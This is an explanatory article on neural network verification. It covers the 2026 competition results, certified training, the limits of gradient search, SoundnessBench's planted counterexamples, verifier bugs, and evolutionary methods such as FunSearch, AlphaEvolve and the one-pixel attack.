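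In the competition, each team chooses between machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processor cores, and another has 32 and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. In 2026, ten of the 13 teams chose the graphics processor, including the top eight. The choice of machine does not explain the ranking by itself, since fifth-placed NNV used the graphics processor for only one of its methods, and PyRAT came third in 2025 on a machine without one.

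### The 2026 ranking

α,β-CROWN won the regular track, as it had in 2025, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. The column for wrong answers includes counterexamples that were missing or invalid.

| Tool | Score | "Holds" | "Violated" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
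| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN had the best score on 21 benchmarks and lost most of its remaining points on vision transformers. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94 per cent. NeuralSAT would have finished third without its wrong answers.

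SuperSimple relies on CROWN and α-CROWN for its proofs and never splits the problem, so its results show how much splitting adds. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. It ran on a machine with no graphics processor, which may explain some of the difference.

### A verifier written with Claude Code

Vibecheck entered the competition for the first time in 2026 and finished less than 3 per cent behind the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software whose developers tell an AI what they want and let it write most of the code. Vibecheck matched or beat α,β-CROWN on 15 of the 24 benchmarks.

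This shows that an AI agent can now turn published verification methods into a leading tool within months, at least when experts direct it. Bak has been building verifiers for years, and his older tool, nnenum, came eleventh. Most of Vibecheck's components were already known, including zonotopes, integer programming and optimised slopes. Wehbe and Bak describe only its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors as "maybe new". The task also suits an agent because earlier competitions provide rival tools to compare against and thousands of test problems.

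It is harder to judge how far to trust the tool's proofs. The competition recorded no wrong answers among the tool's 1,947 "holds" results, but its rules catch only some false proofs. The tool's agreement with α,β-CROWN is some reassurance, but less than if the two used unrelated methods. The question would be largely settled if the tool produced proofs that others could check.

### Photographs in 100 categories

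CIFAR-100 is a collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories. The competition uses two networks trained on it, with 100 images for each. The networks have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and 17 and 19 convolutional layers, each of which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, left out images that CROWN could verify by itself. It kept the instances with known counterexamples, about 18 per cent of the total, to catch unsound tools. The time limit is 100 seconds.

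| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Solved (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 33 | 79.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 33 | 68.5% |
| Bright | 89 | 33 | 61.0% |
| PyRAT | 88 | 31 | 59.5% |
| NNV | 93 | 12 | 52.5% |
| ACT | 35 | 14 | 24.5% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 16.5% |
| n2v | 0 | 32 | 16.0% |

SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as the best tools but proved no properties. It may have run out of time on some images, though the selection had also removed the images that suit its method. On MalBeWare, a malware classification benchmark without that selection, optimised slopes were nearly always enough for a proof, and SuperSimple proved 120 properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

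Even the winner left 40 of the CIFAR-100 instances undecided. No tool found a counterexample for more than 33, so many of the 40 may be true properties that nobody can yet prove within the time limit.

### Training networks to be provable

Developers can also make the network easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on the training images. *Certified training* also adjusts them to improve bounds on the margins over a box around each image. It usually computes these bounds with intervals, which is fast enough to repeat at every training step. In the trained network, even these crude bounds are fairly tight, and more of the ReLUs stay on or off throughout each box. ReluSplitter does the opposite when it rewrites a network to make its fixed ReLUs undecided.

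The drawback is lower accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with MTL-IBP, which combines the interval method with training on the worst inputs that a gradient attack finds. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network labels correctly and that the verifier proved robust. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200. Ladner and colleagues give these figures:

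| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

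Good networks without certified training label well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Kaulen's smaller network labels 83.54 per cent correctly for a radius of 2/255, and only 57.19 per cent for 8/255. At the larger radius, the verifier proved robustness for little more than a third of the images.

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, using about 35 days of computing time. These timeouts make it impossible to tell which of the first two networks is more robust. The wide one has the lower certified accuracy, but if the property held in every query that timed out, its certified accuracy would be 74.61 per cent, compared with 72.62 per cent for the smaller one. Kaulen argues that better certified training will have limited practical value if verifiers cannot establish the guarantees in a reasonable time.

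There were fewer timeouts at 8/255 than at 2/255, even though each pixel can change by four times as much. This is partly because these networks misclassify more than 40 per cent of the images before any perturbation, and those images need no proof. Training for a larger radius also forces the network towards weights that are easier to bound.

Kaulen turned 60 of the queries into a competition benchmark. For each network he chose two that had taken α,β-CROWN up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three on which it had timed out. The competition allowed about six minutes per instance on average. α,β-CROWN again did best, solving 63.3 per cent of the set with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 55 per cent, NeuralSAT 33.3 and PyRAT 26.7. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but again proved nothing. Kaulen deliberately favoured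 hard queries, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary test image.

### What 138 million parameters means

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. These results alone do not show that verifiers now scale to networks of that size.

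For some of the 18 properties, this means very little. An input to VGG-16 has 150,528 colour values, and the properties range from changing a single pixel to changing every value. If only one value may change, and it has the usual 256 levels, running the network 256 times checks every possible image. Changing all three colour values of one pixel gives 256^3, or about 17 million, images, which is still few enough to test one by one. The verifier also covers the numbers between those levels, but an ordinary image file cannot contain them.

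The properties that let all 150,528 values change do need a verifier. Their difficulty depends on how far each value may move, which Ladner and colleagues do not specify in their description. If the changes are small enough, nearly all of the ReLUs stay either on or off for every allowed input, and a few passes through the network can settle whether the property holds. More parameters make each pass take more computation, but they don't necessarily increase the number of parts to examine. PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved most of the VGG-16 properties but none for the 275-parameter drone controller.

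The sets are also small compared with the range of images a classifier may receive in use. With a radius of 2/255, a proof about one CIFAR photograph covers about one in 10^5251 of the possible images of that size. It excludes nearly every other photograph of the same object, because moving the camera slightly or shifting the picture by one pixel usually changes many pixel values by more than two levels out of 255.

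Certified accuracy partly makes up for this, because it estimates how often a proof would succeed on new images of the same kind. A guarantee about a particular new image requires running the verifier again, and the time limits for the VGG-16 properties averaged 20 minutes each.

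## Hidden counterexamples: what gradient search misses

Many verifiers search for a counterexample with projected gradient descent (PGD) before they attempt a proof. On a small network this takes less than a second, and if PGD finds one, no proof is needed. But PGD uses only the slope at its current point, so it can settle at a local optimum and never come near a counterexample.

### Following the slope

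PGD needs the property as a single number that it can push down. For local robustness, the usual choice is h(x), the smallest margin of the correct label's score over any other label's. Any permitted x with h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample. PGD starts from some permitted input and repeats the step

x_new = P(x − η · sign(∇h(x)))

The gradient ∇h(x) lists the slope of h with respect to each input value. PGD uses only the signs of these slopes, moving every value by the same amount η, down if its slope is positive and up if it is negative. The projection P then moves any value outside its permitted range back to the nearest end of that range. Computing the gradient takes only a few times as long as running the network, however many inputs it has.

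Here is a small function with a trap in it:

h(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 21·ReLU(x − 0.9), for x from −1 to 1

Up to x = 0.9, the last ReLU is off and h = 0.2 + |x|. Beyond that, h falls steeply, from 1.1 at x = 0.9 to −0.9 at x = 1. Every x from 0.955 upwards is a counterexample.

Suppose PGD starts at 0.5 with η = 0.3. The slope is 1, so it moves down to 0.2, where h is 0.4. The slope is still 1, so the second step takes it to −0.1, where h is 0.3. There the slope is −1, so the third step takes it back to 0.2. PGD then alternates between these two points forever and never finds a counterexample. With smaller steps it would settle near 0, a *local minimum*, where h is 0.2 and every nearby point is higher, so it would not find one either.

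A run that starts at 0.92 succeeds in one step. The slope there is −20, so PGD moves to 1.22, and the projection brings it back to 1, where h is −0.9.

Branch and bound needs only one split on this function. If the last ReLU is off, h is at least 0.2, because the other two ReLUs cannot output negative numbers. If the last ReLU is on, x is at least 0.9 and h equals 19.1 − 20x, which is lowest at x = 1.

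### Restarts

The usual remedy for a local minimum is to rerun PGD from other random starting points. The starting points that lead to a counterexample form its *basin*. In the example, the basin is everything above 0.9, or 5 per cent of the range. The chance that 20 random starts all miss it is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. With 100 starts, it falls to 0.6 per cent.

With more inputs, the basin can be far smaller. Suppose a function has ten inputs, and PGD reaches the counterexample only if each input starts in the right 5 per cent of its range. The basin is then 0.05^10, or about 10^-13, of the permitted set, and a million restarts have about one chance in ten million of hitting it. But adding inputs doesn't always shrink the basin. If half of all starting points lead to a counterexample, ten restarts will all fail less than once in 1,000 attempts, whether the network has five inputs or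 150,000.

The tester doesn't know which case applies. If 1,000 random starts all fail, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the basins of all counterexamples together cover less than about 0.3 per cent of the permitted set. This is a stronger result than random sampling gives, because a basin is usually larger than the set of counterexamples inside it, but it doesn't prove that there are no counterexamples.

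Strong and colleagues measured how far gradient methods fall short. They modified Marabou to find the highest value an output can reach, instead of answering yes or no, and compared this exact maximum with the values found by the fast gradient sign method, PGD and L-BFGS (which also estimates how the slope changes). The 360 queries concerned the ACAS Xu networks and some small networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. The gradient methods often came close to the maximum, and L-BFGS came closest, but on some queries the gap was substantial. PGD took a median of 0.19 seconds, while the exact solvers had up to two hours and still failed on many of the ACAS Xu queries. The comparison leaves those queries out, so it doesn't show how well PGD did on the hardest ones.

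### Defences that removed the slope

PGD also fails if the gradient contains no useful information. Suppose a developer tries to protect an image classifier by rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. The classifier's output then changes in jumps and is flat in between, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. The classifier looks robust, but all the counterexamples may still exist.

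In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences against such attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven of the defences relied on gradients that were missing, random or misleading. The researchers adapted their attacks to each of these seven and broke six completely and one partly. If a defence uses rounding, for example, an attacker can apply the rounding when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient. If a defence makes random changes to the image, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

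The paper also lists warning signs. The gradients are probably at fault if random sampling finds failures that PGD misses, or if PGD fails even when it can change the image without limit, since it could then turn the image into a picture of something else.

Researchers who propose a defence are now expected to check for these signs and to design attacks against their own method. Many also run AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, which includes one that uses no gradients. These practices catch many false claims of robustness, but when a defence withstands them, that only shows that the attacks tried have failed.

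### Planting a counterexample

A useful substitute can often replace a missing gradient. PGD is harder to improve when the gradient is accurate but leads away from the counterexample, as it does from most starting points in the small example above. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained networks to behave this way.

Hidden counterexamples are meant to test verifiers, not attacks. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set of vision transformer problems. No entrant had a counterexample to any of them, so the results stood until people discovered that a fault in Marabou's use of an external solver had made the proofs unsound. To catch such errors, the organisers would need problems known to have counterexamples. The counterexamples must also be hard to find, because a verifier that finds one with PGD never runs the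 code that produces proofs.

The networks are small, with 10, 25 or 75 inputs and two possible labels. For each network, Zhou and colleagues generated 20 random inputs with random labels and drew a box of radius 0.2 or 0.5 around each. In ten of these boxes, they chose a point to become the counterexample. Every coordinate of this point lies in the outermost 2 per cent of the distance from the centre to the edge, so the point is close to a corner of the box. A box with 25 inputs has about 34 million corners.

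They then trained the network for 5,000 rounds with two goals:

- It should give each planted point the wrong label, by a margin of 0.01.
- It should give the right label to the worst points that PGD can find in any of the 20 boxes.

The second goal is *adversarial training*, a common way of making networks more robust. Each round uses PGD to search for failures, with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and trains the network to correct the ones PGD finds. The remaining failures are therefore those PGD tends to miss.

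The two goals conflict, and simpler versions of the training did not work well. Without the limit on the margin, training kept strengthening the wrong answer, which made the counterexample easier to find. In four test settings, training without the limit hid at most 1.2 out of ten counterexamples on average, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it. Later training also tended to undo earlier corrections, so Zhou and colleagues kept training the network on the failures from the last 300 rounds. When they used only the latest failures, no counterexample stayed hidden.

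After training, they attacked every box with 1,000 PGD restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack. All 260 planted points on the 26 networks were real counterexamples. The attacks found a counterexample in 54 of the boxes and none in the other 206 (79 per cent).

For two of the networks, the team measured how far a planted point is from the nearest input with the right label. The average distances were about 0.0003 and 0.0007, in boxes of radius 0.5 and 0.2. They used PGD for this measurement too, so the true distances may be smaller.

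### Verifiers that proved false properties

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds for each of the 206 problems. All the properties are false, so a verifier is wrong whenever it reports that one holds.

| Verifier | False proofs | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
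| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh and vision transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause, a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its average, and auto_LiRPA assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap or leave gaps. In these networks they did, and the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug, but two verifiers that share code may still agree and both be wrong. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their program works with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

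PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not run the 20 vision-transformer problems. On the rest, PyRAT gave no false results but found no counterexamples. The other verifiers missed most of the counterexamples. A complete verifier would find them all eventually, but 100 seconds was usually too short, even for networks with so few inputs.

The benchmark can also miss serious bugs. In one experiment, the team made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT randomly discard some of the new subproblems each time the tools split a problem. On four of the networks, neither tool produced a false proof that would expose the bug until it was discarding at least 38 per cent of them.

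*SoundnessBench* cannot show whether a verifier wrongly rejects true properties. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* tests for this using instances whose properties are true by construction. It reports several numerical tolerance issues and a bug in popular verifiers.

### The 2026 edition

The competition adopted a version of the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues state that every property in the 2025 edition was false, so a tool could avoid errors simply by never answering "holds". The 2026 edition mixes true and false properties. It has 60 problems on two networks, with an average of 150 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

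| Tool | "Holds" | "Violated" | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39.6 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 26.4 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 26.4 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved the most problems, but its team also proposed the benchmark. Its one wrong answer cost it first place. The results do not show whether the wrong answers were false proofs or invalid counterexamples, so NeuralSAT's eight are not necessarily signs of another bug in its proofs.

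At least 45 of the 60 properties are false, and SuperSimple, which relies on PGD to find counterexamples, refuted none of them. But n2v also uses PGD and refuted 14, so a different gradient search might have found some counterexamples that SuperSimple missed. The success of α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck shows that the counterexamples are hidden only from the attacks used in training and testing. Zhou and colleagues suggest retraining the networks against any new attack that finds some of them.

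### What a simple search can find

SuperSimple did much better on networks that had not been trained to hide counterexamples. Over the whole regular track it found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but it has results on only 17 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 17 it found 1,007 and α,β-CROWN found 1,087, which is 93 per cent as many.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
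| safeNLP | 662 | 662 |
| CORA | 127 | 126 |
| SAT ReLU | 50 | 34 |
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 38 |
| SoundnessBench | 45 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 38 | 35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 |
| MalBeWare | 29 | 29 |
| ReluSplitter | 24 | 24 |
| Certified training | 11 | 11 |
| Seven others | 21 | 15 |

More than half of the difference comes from SoundnessBench, and most of the rest from the logical formulas and ACAS Xu. On the same 17 benchmarks, SuperSimple proved 544 properties, less than a third of the 1,730 that α,β-CROWN proved. Finding counterexamples in these networks is mostly easy, and the more elaborate verifiers lead because they prove more properties.

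Almost two thirds of SuperSimple's counterexamples came from one benchmark, safeNLP. It uses two networks, each with 128 ReLUs, to classify sentences that people type to a chatbot. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. A property holds if the network gives the same answer throughout a box containing many rewordings of one sentence. The developers had trained these networks against a PGD attack, but 61 per cent of the properties were still false. Without safeNLP, SuperSimple found 345 counterexamples on its benchmarks and α,β-CROWN found 425, so SuperSimple's count falls to 81 per cent of α,β-CROWN's.

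These percentages include only counterexamples that some tool has found. On CIFAR-100, five tools found 33 each. There may be no others, or the tools may all search in similar ways and miss the same ones. Some benchmarks were also selected with PGD. For instance, the α,β-CROWN team removed images from the vision-transformer benchmark if PGD found a counterexample within 1,000 restarts.

ACAS Xu gives a cleaner measurement because three verifiers settled all 186 problems and agreed that 139 properties hold and 47 are false. SuperSimple's search failed to find counterexamples for nine of the 47 false properties, or 19 per cent, even though the networks have only five inputs and nobody tried to hide the counterexamples.

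It makes sense to run a gradient search first because it is fast and often succeeds. If it finds nothing, the chance that a counterexample still exists depends heavily on the network. Among the problems where SuperSimple found no counterexample, the property was false in 9 of 148 for ACAS Xu (6 per cent), 0 of 418 for safeNLP, and at least 45 of 60 for SoundnessBench (75 per cent). These figures are known only because other tools settled nearly all of the problems.

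## Evolutionary search: new combinatorial constructions, fooling images and a black-box competitor

Gradient search gets stuck where a network's output is flat, and it is hard to use without access to the network's weights. Evolutionary methods need only a score for each input they try. They have set records on mathematical problems with search spaces as large as an image classifier's, and researchers have used them since 2014 to find inputs on which networks fail.

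### Variation, scoring and selection

In each round, or *generation*, an evolutionary search changes or combines members of its population, scores the results and keeps the better ones. When the search is testing a property of a network, the score can be the margin h from the previous section, which is zero or less at a counterexample. Computing h takes one run of the network, so the method also works on a network that the tester can reach only through a website.

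The methods differ mainly in how they create and keep candidates:

- *Differential evolution* takes one candidate and adds a multiple of the difference between two others. The result replaces an old candidate if it scores better.
- *Particle swarm optimisation* gives each candidate a velocity and pulls it towards the best point it has visited and the best point any candidate has visited.
- *Quality-diversity search* looks for many good candidates that differ from one another. MAP-Elites, a well-known version, sorts candidates into cells by some characteristic, such as the length of a program, and keeps the best one in each cell.

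In the previous section, PGD got stuck on a small function because the slope led it to 0, away from the counterexamples above 0.955. Differential evolution can get past the peak at 0.9 without computing a slope. Suppose it has candidates at 0.6, 0.5 and −0.3, and multiplies differences by 0.5. One possible new candidate is 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.5 − (−0.3)) = 1, where h is −0.9.

It could also have failed. Below 0.9 the best scores are near 0, so selection gradually gathers the population there. The differences between candidates then shrink, and the jumps become too short to get past 0.9.

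### A record cap set

A *cap set* is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to all zeros. Lists are added position by position, modulo 3, so 3 counts as 0. The cap set problem is to find the largest such collection. The lists that contain only 0s and 1s form a cap set, because three numbers that are each 0 or 1 add up to 0 or 3 only if they are all the same. For n = 8 this gives 2^8 = 256 lists.

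The largest known cap set for n = 8 had 496 lists until Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, reported one with 512, which they found using Google DeepMind's FunSearch system. There are 3^8 = 6,561 lists to choose from, and *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later system, puts the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about 10^779.

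FunSearch evolves a short program that gives every list a priority, rather than evolving the set itself. A fixed routine goes through the lists from highest priority to lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple, so every program that runs properly produces a valid cap set. The program's score is the size of that set.

FunSearch prompts a language model with two earlier programs, the lower-scoring one first, and the model writes a third. FunSearch divides the population into separate *islands* so that variations on one mediocre idea can't fill all of it. Every four hours, it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each of them from the best program on a surviving island. The experiments used around a million samples from the model.

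Only four of 140 runs found a set of size 512. At that rate, there is a 56 per cent chance that 20 runs would all miss it, and those failures would not show whether such a set exists.

Checking the set is easy. Any two lists determine the third that would complete a forbidden triple, so a checker needs one look-up for each of the 130,816 pairs. But nobody knows whether 512 is the maximum. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6, where it is 112. That gives an upper limit for n = 8. The last two positions can take nine combinations of values, and the lists that share a combination form a six-position cap set, which has at most 112 lists. So no cap set for n = 8 has more than 1,008 lists, a limit that evolutionary search would not have produced however long it ran.

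The same gap exists for large n, where the maximum grows roughly like C^n for some constant C. Romera-Paredes and his co-authors raised the proven lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202, while the upper bound is 2.756. Some of the improvement came from reading the evolved code. One program treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, which revealed a symmetry. The researchers then searched only the much smaller space of solutions with this kind of symmetry. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), they recall that much larger sets soon followed.

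*X-evolve* matches the 512 and raises the lower bound to 2.2203. The new bound is more informative than the match because, as *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) warns, language models trained after FunSearch's publication may have seen its winning program. The gains from increasing n are shrinking. Going from 15 to 21 added 0.0006 to the bound, from 21 to 24 added 0.0002, and from 24 to 27 added 0.0001. The bound may be approaching the true value of C, or only this construction's limit.

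### AlphaEvolve and later systems

Google DeepMind followed FunSearch in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which can evolve code in any programming language. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop in which language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator scores the results, and only the best correct programs return to the database. AlphaEvolve uses islands or MAP-Elites to keep the population varied.

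*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports using AlphaEvolve mainly in a "search mode", in which each evolved program is itself a search procedure. One call to a language model can produce a program that tries a great many constructions, using little compute for each.

AlphaEvolve's best-known results are small improvements on old records. It arranged 593 equal spheres in 11-dimensional space so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The lowest proven upper limit on the number of spheres was 868. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 that a method from 1969 requires.

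*Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) mentions a third result, on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. If the numbers from 1 to 2n are divided into two sets of n, some difference between a member of one set and a member of the other must occur often. Erdős asked how few times the most common difference can occur. AlphaEvolve found a step function that describes a good division and lowers the upper bound from 0.380927n to 0.380924n. As with the spheres, the construction gives a bound on one side only, and the best lower bound, about 0.379n, came from a separate proof.

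Similar systems continue to appear. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites three from March 2026: CodeEvolve, EvoX and KernelFoundry, which evolves code for graphics processors.

### Partial credit

These problems all suit evolution because a computer can score a candidate quickly and exactly, a slightly better candidate gets a slightly better score, and one good construction is enough. Romera-Paredes and colleagues list fast evaluation and graded scores among the conditions under which FunSearch works best. They consider theorem proving unsuitable because it is unclear how to score an incomplete proof. The method does suit the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a logical formula as possible, since each candidate can be scored by the number of clauses it satisfies.

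But partial credit is no guide to when to stop a search. The pigeonhole formula for ten pigeons and nine holes has 415 clauses. An evolutionary search can satisfy 414 of them by putting nine pigeons in separate holes and leaving out the tenth. It can run forever without reaching 415, because the formula has no solution, but the scores would look the same if a solution existed and the search were stuck.

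Occasionally a separate bound shows how close a search result is to the best possible. FunSearch also evolved a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time. In a test with 100,000 items, this rule used 0.03 per cent more bins than a proven lower bound, compared with 3.79 per cent for the usual rule of choosing the fullest bin with enough room. The bound, which did not come from the search, shows that no other rule could do more than about 0.03 per cent better on that test.

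The score must also measure what the user wants. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), people who use AlphaEvolve typically start with a clear mathematical goal but must still define many of the problem's details. If they omit a constraint, the search can favour candidates that exploit the omission, because it selects whatever scores well.

### Unrecognisable images

Falsifying a property of a network also meets these conditions. Running the network takes little compute, the margin usually measures how close an input comes to violating the property, and one counterexample is enough.

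In an early demonstration, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that people could not recognise but that networks labelled with 99.99 per cent confidence. One network classified handwritten digits, and another classified photographs from a version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories. They used MAP-Elites with one cell per category, so they could search for fooling images in every category in a single run. An image that evolved towards "lion" could move to another cell if it scored better there.

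They represented images in two ways. The first evolved every pixel separately and produced images that looked like television static. On ImageNet, it reached at least 99 per cent confidence in only 45 categories after 20,000 generations, and the median confidence across categories was about 22 per cent. The second evolved small formulas that draw regular patterns, and reached a median confidence of 88 per cent after 5,000 generations. As with FunSearch's programs, searching for a compact description worked better than searching for each element separately.

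These images show that high confidence doesn't mean a picture resembles anything. They are not counterexamples in the strict sense used so far, because nobody can write down the set X of all unrecognisable images. A verifier could check a narrower property, such as that no image within a small distance of a particular static image receives more than 50 per cent confidence for any label.

### Changing one pixel

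In the one-pixel attack, the set X consists of exactly those images that differ from a given image in a single pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai searched this set with differential evolution in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Each candidate is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new red, green and blue values. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives the population size as 400. The search tries to lower the score, which is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

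Su and colleagues changed the networks' labels for 68.36 per cent of the test images in the data-science website Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10 and 16.04 per cent of those from ImageNet. The networks gave the wrong labels average confidences of 73.22 and 22.91 per cent respectively. The success rate depends heavily on the test images used. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists rates of 64 to 72 per cent for three networks on the Kaggle images, but 23 to 35 per cent on the original CIFAR-10 images.

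A photograph with 1,024 pixels has about 1.7 × 10^10 one-pixel variants. A hundred generations of 400 candidates would test 40,000 of them, or one in 430,000, so a failed attack is very weak evidence that no variant fools the network. A computer that classifies 100,000 images a second could test every variant of that photograph in two days and establish whether any of them does.

Exhaustive search is no longer possible when a few more pixels may change. With unrestricted colours, there are about 10^49 ways to change five pixels. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a variant that changes five pixels by an average of 19.39 levels per colour, which is harder to notice.

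Resistance to one attack is also little evidence of resistance to another. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network may withstand small changes spread over the whole image but fail when one pixel changes a lot, or vice versa.

### SobolBox

These attacks were not meant to prove anything. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, uses similar methods but also reports that properties hold. It treats the network as a black box and assumes that any violation is most likely to lie near the highest or lowest outputs. Ladner and colleagues reproduce Das's description of the 2026 version, which works in four stages:

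1. It runs the network on points from a Sobol sequence, which covers the input region more evenly than random points do, and checks the outputs for a violation.
2. If it finds none, it starts from the most promising points and looks for more extreme outputs with a particle swarm and L-BFGS-B, a local optimiser.
3. It checks the best points and searches around them for nearby counterexamples.
4. It treats the lowest and highest outputs found as the network's full range, and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether that range excludes a violation. If it does, SobolBox answers "unsatisfiable".

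The particle swarm appears to be new, since Kaulen and colleagues mention only local refinement in the standard mode of the 2025 version. *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) describes a closely related tool that samples differently but also passes estimated output ranges to Z3.

Sampling evenly helps most when there are few inputs. The small function with a trap has counterexamples in the top 2.25 per cent of its range. The first 64 points of a one-dimensional Sobol sequence divide the range into equal steps and include 0.96875, which is a counterexample. If the 64 points were random, there would be a 23 per cent chance that none was a counterexample. But keeping that spacing for every input takes 64^5 points (about a billion) for five inputs and 64^30 (about 10^54) for thirty.

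### Confident but unsound

Das describes the "unsatisfiable" answers as high-confidence but unsound, because SobolBox estimates the output range from only the outputs its search has found. That range may be too narrow, whereas a sound verifier's range contains every possible output.

In the example with the trap, suppose the search had settled at x = 0 and the highest value it had found was 1.1, close to x = 0.9. SobolBox would take the range of h to be 0.2 to 1.1. Z3 would correctly show that no number in this range is zero or less, and SobolBox would report that the property holds. The report would be wrong, because h falls to −0.9 at x = 1, which is outside the range given to Z3.

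The method does not prove that the extremes the optimiser found are the true minimum and maximum. If they are, the conclusion is right. The optimiser is more likely to find the true extremes when a network has few inputs and a smooth output, so the answers deserve some confidence in that case.

### Results in 2026

SobolBox attempted 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The table compares its correct answers with α,β-CROWN's, using the results published by Ladner et al.

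| Benchmark | Inputs | "Violated": SobolBox / α,β-CROWN | "Holds": SobolBox / α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice | 2 | 12 / 12 | 20 / 20 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 1 / 1 | 59 / 59 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 42 / 47 | 115 / 139 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 5 | 10 / 12 | 9 / 8 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 2–6 | 6 / 6 | 0 / 6 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 203 / 662 | 0 / 418 |
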